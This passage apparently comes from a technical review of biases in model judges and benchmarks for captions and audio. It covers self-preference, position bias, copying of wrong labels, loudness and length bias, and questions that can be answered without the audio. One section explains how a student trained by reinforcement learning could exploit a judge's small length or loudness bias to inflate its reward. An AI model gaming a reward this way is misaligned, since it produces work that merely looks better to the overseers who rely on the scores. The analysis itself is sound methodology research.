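| GPT-4o alone | 1.08 | 56.1 | 61.5 |
| Pomms, three members | 0.45 | 56.6 | 62.7 |
| Pomms, five members | 0.15 | 56.4 | 59.0 |

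Agreement is a rank correlation multiplied by 100. The weights came from Nebula's training data, so Flickr8k-Expert is the harder test. The five-member panel did slightly worse than GPT-4o on it. Koyama and colleagues don't explain how they calculated a single self-preference score for a panel. A more direct comparison uses GPT-4o's captions, for which GPT-4o's score was 1.08 and the panel's was 0.23. The panel seems to reduce self-preference with little loss of agreement with people.

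Even if their self-preference is low, members that share a component may accept some of the same false captions. Of the five members, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision contain Qwen language models, and LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL2 use the same vision encoder.

Voting can make this problem worse. Suppose a panel of three judges scores students A and B from the earlier example, and counts an error when at least two judges catch it. Each related judge catches 20% of A's inherited errors, and each unrelated judge catches 80%. Every judge catches 80% of the other errors, and the judges catch or miss errors independently of one another.

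| Judges | Errors counted for A | Errors counted for B |
|---|---|---|
| One related judge | 44 | 64 |
| Three related | 42 | 72 |
| Two related, one unrelated | 54 | 72 |
| One related, two unrelated | 78 | 72 |
| Three unrelated | 90 | 72 |
| True number | 100 | 80 |

Three related judges favour the worse student by a wider margin than one does, because a single judge catches a few of the shared errors, and on a panel the other two can outvote it. The panel ranks the students correctly only when most of its judges don't share the labeller's error. A builder can try to make the judges' errors less alike. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) tries this with a committee that looks for hallucinations in answers about images. The committee has five judges from four model families, with three different training sets prepared for fine-tuning them.

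Whether the judges really differ on the labeller's errors is something only human labels can establish. Li and colleagues tested several corrections for GPT-4 as a judge of models trained on its outputs, using pairs with human verdicts. They measured

error bias = share of the rival's true wins that the judge gives to the related student − share of the student's true wins that it gives to the rival

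The bias was 17.8 points without correction. Paraphrasing and prompt instructions didn't help, and asking the judge to reason step by step reduced it only to 15.6. Adjusting the judge's scores with a held-out set worked best, reducing the bias to 7.3.

For captions, people could check a sample from each student and record which errors the judge also catches. In 500 captions per student, they would find about 50 errors by A and 40 by B, and the judge would have caught about 22 (44%) and 32 (80%) of these. These catch rates are far enough apart to show that the judge's ranking is unreliable. People would need to measure the rate separately for each student, because an average over both would hide the difference.

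Determining which student is better takes more work. If each caption contains at most one error, people would have to check about 1,600 captions from each student before the difference between 10% and 8% exceeded twice its standard error. Combining human checks with the judge's scores can reduce that number, but Kohli cites a proof that it can reduce it by at most half, to about 800 captions per student, when the judge is no more capable than the model it scores.

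## Judges and benchmarks for sound and speech

An audio judge can often reach a verdict from the transcript, the prompt or the order of the clips, without using the recording. Researchers test for this by changing one part of the input and checking whether the verdict changes as it should.

### Same words, different tone

Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, had a speech generator read each of 189 short inputs in two tones of voice, such as angry and sad. They generated a spoken reply to suit each version. The judge received one recording and both replies, and had to choose the reply that suited the recording. A judge that goes by the words alone picks the same reply for both versions, so it scores 50%.

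In another test, the judge received both recordings and had to match them to the replies. In both tests, the prompt included an instruction to pay attention to emotion.

| Judge | One recording | Both recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 65.3% | 91.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 60.1% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 55.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-Omni-7B | 47.1% | 54.1% |

A judge should do somewhat better with both recordings than with one, because the second is extra evidence. Suppose the judge's impression of the tone is a number with normally distributed noise, and the two tones are d standard deviations apart. If the judge has no general preference for either reply, its accuracy is Φ(d/2) with one recording and Φ(d/√2) with both, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A judge that scores 65% with one recording should then score about 71% with both. Gemini-3-Pro scored 91% with both, so it probably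 prefers one of the replies when it has only one recording.

Two further tests support this. On 19% of the items, Gemini-3-Pro chose the wrong reply from the recording, although it named the emotion correctly and, when told the emotion in writing, chose the right reply. The test with one recording is closer to how builders use judges, so accuracy with both recordings overstates how reliable a judge will be.

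Longer conversations were harder. If the right reply depended on when the speaker had become frustrated, all eleven judges scored between 47% and 55% with one recording, while human annotators scored 88% to 92%.

### A wrong label in the prompt

*Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six judges would copy a wrong label. The judges had to name the emotion in acted recordings, given the audio and a written description that contained a false emotion label. Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy fell from 47% with audio alone to 10%, and Audio Flamingo 3's fell from 68% to 38%. The other four judges scored 5% or less.

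When asked to name the spoken language, four of the six judges rejected the false label at least 97% of the time. Park and colleagues conclude that the audio overrode the label, but this result doesn't show that the judges used the sound. The description also contained the transcript and speaker details, and five of the judges could name the language from those alone at least 96% of the time.

Another of their tests is better evidence because it paired the audio with a wrong label and no description. Gemini-3-Flash never repeated a wrong language, but it repeated a wrong emotion 58% to 85% of the time, depending on where the label appeared in the prompt. Audio Flamingo 3 identified the language from audio alone 99% of the time, yet it repeated a wrong one up to 89% of the time. A judge can therefore repeat a wrong label from the prompt even when it is able to recognise the right one from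 the audio.

### Swapping the clips

A judge that picks the first clip in both orders has picked a different clip each time. Let ℓ be the share of pairs for which it picks the same position in both orders, and g the share of all its verdicts that favour the better clip. Verdicts that depend only on position are right half the time, so

accuracy when the judge picks the same clip both times = (g − ℓ/2) ÷ (1 − ℓ)

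Park and colleagues had models compare 40 clean clips with noisy copies. Gemini-3-Flash chose the clean clip 98% of the time, while Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen3-Omni-Thinking picked the same position for every pair. Qwen3-Omni-Instruct had ℓ = 0.38 and g = 0.26. By the formula, only about 11% of its consistent choices were the clean clip, so it could evidently tell the clips apart but favoured the noisy one.

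A judge's accuracy on one task is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Audio Flamingo 3 told angry speech from neutral speech with 95% accuracy. Accuracy also depends on the input format. Gemini-3-Flash matched speakers correctly 88% of the time when the clips were joined into one recording, but when they were sent as separate files, it picked the same position every time. In *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025), joining the clips also raised GPT-4o-Audio's accuracy at comparing pronunciations from 46%, no better than guessing, to 66%.

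### Loudness, length and liveliness

Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, changed one property of a clip at a time and asked five judges which version had better speech quality. They also asked 15 people about a sample of the pairs. The table gives the share of verdicts for the changed clip, counting ties as half:

| Change | Judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| Louder by 6 decibels | 57.8% | 61.2% |
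| Fuller wording with the same meaning | 70.7% | 54.7% |
| Happy instead of neutral | 53.1% | 40.7% |
| Sad instead of neutral | 40.3% | 21.7% |

The human figures come from only 12 to 18 pairs per change, but listeners favoured the louder clips at least as much as the judges did. Comparing the judges with listeners would therefore not expose this bias. For wording, the judges' preference was much stronger than the listeners'.

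Duration alone doesn't explain the preference for fuller wording. Padding the shorter sentence with silence lowered its share to 41%, and repeating the sentence lowered it to 46%. The fuller sentence still won 70% of the time against a padded clip of equal length.

Prompt instructions and a judge's own explanations are weak safeguards against bias. Telling Gemini-3.1-Pro not to let length influence its verdict lowered its preference for fuller wording only from 70.1% to 69.5%. UniSRM, a specialised judge, favoured louder clips, but when Huo and colleagues searched its explanations for words such as "loud" and "volume", they found none.

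Manakul and colleagues found that every judge they tested tended to prefer the longer of two spoken answers that people had rated as equally good. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) found the same preference in people, but weaker (+12.9%, compared with +17.3% for model judges).

Even so, the judges ranked whole systems well. In Manakul and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of chatbots correlated at 0.93 with the human ranking, and a panel of three Gemini-2.5-Flash judges with different prompts reached 0.91 for 13 speech systems. Only about 20% of the chatbot comparisons were ties, and the preference for longer responses did not favour particular chatbots. The chatbot test also depends mostly on words, because people judged text that a speech generator later read aloud.

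*What Comes Next?* (2026) found that scores from speech judges varied less across systems than scores from text and image judges, and may not be precise enough to rank similar systems reliably.

### Why a good ranking can hide a bad reward

Suppose a judge's score is

score = quality + b × length

where b is small. If two systems write answers of the same average length, the bias adds the same amount to both averages and the ranking is correct.

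In reinforcement learning, the judge scores several answers by one student to the same prompt. These answers are often about equally good, so length can decide which ones score highest. GRPO, the method used for Omni-R1, makes this worse because it divides each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation of the scores. If four equally good answers score 7.0, 7.1, 7.2 and 7.3 in order of length, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 1, 4, 7 and 10 would give the same advantages, so a tiny bias can have as much influence as a large difference in quality.

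The student can also keep exploiting the bias by writing longer answers. Once its answers are longer than those of other systems, the bias no longer cancels out in the ranking either. Huo and colleagues warn that a judge used as a reward could similarly favour systems that simply produce louder speech. Neither they nor Manakul and colleagues trained a model to test this, so the size of the effect is unknown.

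### How a caption error becomes a wrong answer

Benchmarks with fixed answers avoid a judge's biases, but a model may have written the questions and answers. *MuChoMusic* (2024) used a model to generate them from human-written descriptions of music, and people then reviewed them. If a captioning model writes the descriptions instead, its errors can end up in the answer key.

Rouditchenko and colleagues noted this risk in the training questions for Omni-R1. In a benchmark, the same risk affects the scores. If the answer key lists a guitar that the captioner invented, a student that correctly detects no instrument has to guess, while one that inherited the captioner's error gets the point.

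A few such questions can reverse a ranking. Imagine a benchmark of 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a false answer like this. Student A answers 95% of the sound questions correctly and guesses among four options on the rest. Student B answers 93% of the sound questions correctly but gives the false answer to 80% of the others. Their expected scores are

A: 0.95 × 950 + 0.25 × 50 = 915

B: 0.93 × 950 + 0.80 × 50 = 923.5

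Having a language model check the questions does not solve this. In *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness*, He, Du and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-235B write 571,118 audio questions, mostly from captions, and then grade them for quality. The model worked from text at both steps, so it could not have detected a question about a sound that was not in the recording. To reduce this risk, they avoided source datasets built with audio-language models.

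Some papers have measured error rates in other kinds of benchmark. In *ORCA*, Sedláček, Barahona and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,000 questions from MMAU and MMAR and corrected 73 answers (3.6%) and 402 questions (20.1%). MMAU's answers come from human annotators, so these figures don't show how often model-written answers are wrong. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) used language models to check 4,308 answers from English speech benchmarks and reports errors in 5.1% of them. Most of the errors were in a set of web questions whose answers can be ambiguous or out of date.

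Reference captions can also be incomplete. *AudioCapBench* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1, without access to the audio, to score captions against reference captions. GPT-4.1 can therefore count a real sound as invented if the reference omits it, as can happen with ECHO. The model with the best hallucination score, 7.90 out of 10, scored only 1.63 for accuracy because its captions were brief and generic.

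### Answering without the recording

*Are you really listening?* (Zang, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models that cannot process sound on the questions from *MuChoMusic*. Eight scored above 50%, and the best scored 56.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. One question asks which instrument starts the piece and offers "Synthesizer", "Rueful tune", "Acoustic guitar" and "Vocals". Llama 3.1 70B ruled out "Rueful tune" because it isn't an instrument, then chose "Acoustic guitar" because many songs start with one.

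Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, tested eight audio models on three benchmarks with and without the recordings. They report that the models kept 60% to 72% of their accuracy without audio. That ratio counts lucky guesses as knowledge, so the last column subtracts chance from both scores before dividing:

| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Chance | Share kept, above chance |
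|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 25.0% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 25.0% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro, multiple choice | 50.0% | 36.0% | 25.9% | 42% |

The problem is smaller by this measure but still serious. Gemini-2.5-Flash showed a similar pattern on *MedMosaic* (2026), a medical audio benchmark, scoring 60.5% with audio and 38.1% without it.

Foo and colleagues also report that about 96% of the questions that need audio can be answered from a fragment of the clip. This figure is probably too high, because a question counts as answerable if the model is right on any one fragment. A model guessing independently on five fragments would be right at least once 76% of the time.

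Testing only a text model can underestimate how well a benchmark can be answered without audio. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 60.9% on MMAU without audio, while the language model it was built from scored 45.5%. Audio training may have taught Audio Flamingo 3 what right answers tend to look like. A benchmark can also become easier to guess as models improve. *MMAU-Pro* (2025) reports scores of 16% to 30% for text models, but Foo and colleagues measured 41.0% for a Qwen language model on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions.

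Models can also answer many training questions without the audio. In a study by He and colleagues, three audio models answered the study's training questions with silence in place of the recordings. At least two of the three were right on 54.8% of the questions, compared with about 16% if all three had guessed independently. The share ranged from 26.7% for questions about the timing of sounds to 75.5% for those from CompA-R, a set of reasoning questions.

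Keeping only the questions that models fail without audio can raise the share of wrong answers in a benchmark's answer key. Suppose 5% of the key's answers are wrong, and models without audio guess 55% of the correct answers but only 16% of the wrong ones. After the guessed questions are removed, 9% of the remaining answers are wrong. People should therefore check the questions that remain.

Another fix is to write more plausible wrong options. Zang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write many candidates and kept those that a small text model ranked as most likely. This brought the text models' accuracy down to near chance. However, DeepSeek-V3 worked from a description of the music, so an option meant to be wrong could be correct if the description left out the relevant detail. According to *PianoBench* (2026), experts wrote the questions for HumMusQA and then answered them without the music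 to find weak options.

### Whether audio judges favour related students

Self-preference has been found in image captioning and preference leakage in text, but no published study appears to test whether an audio judge favours a student model trained on captions written by that judge or a related model.

In the closest test, Huo and colleagues found that Qwen-based judges had no significant preference for speech from Qwen3-TTS, a speech generator from the same company. But sharing a company is a weaker connection than training on the judge's own captions, and the test measured speech quality rather than caption accuracy. Miller and colleagues replaced the Gemini-written annotations in their test conversations with GPT-written ones, and the ranking of judges stayed much the same. Gemini is therefore unlikely to have ranked well only because it had helped write the test, but this result provides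 no evidence about student models.

A direct test would be to have two unrelated captioners caption the same clips, then train identical students, one on each set of captions. Each captioner would then judge both students, and people would check the students' captions against the recordings.

### A short check routine

Before relying on an audio judge or benchmark, a builder can run four checks:

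1. **Remove the audio.** Run the student on the benchmark, and the judge on its comparisons, without the recordings. It is better to leave the audio out than to send silence, which can itself affect the answers. The prompt should tell the model to guess, because Zang and colleagues found that text models often declined to answer.
2. **Use both clip orders.** If the judge picks the same position both times, count the pair as a tie. Report how often this happens for each task.
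3. **Match loudness and length.** Set all clips to the same loudness and trim silence from the ends, unless these are part of what the test measures. Then compare the students again using only pairs of answers with similar numbers of words.
4. **Collect human labels on a subset.** If the judge agrees with people about 80% of the time, 250 randomly chosen pairs give a margin of about five percentage points. Several people should label each pair when the question is subjective. In *EmergentTTS-Eval* (2025), agreement among people rating expressive speech was only 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For captions, listeners should mark which stated sounds are really in the recording.
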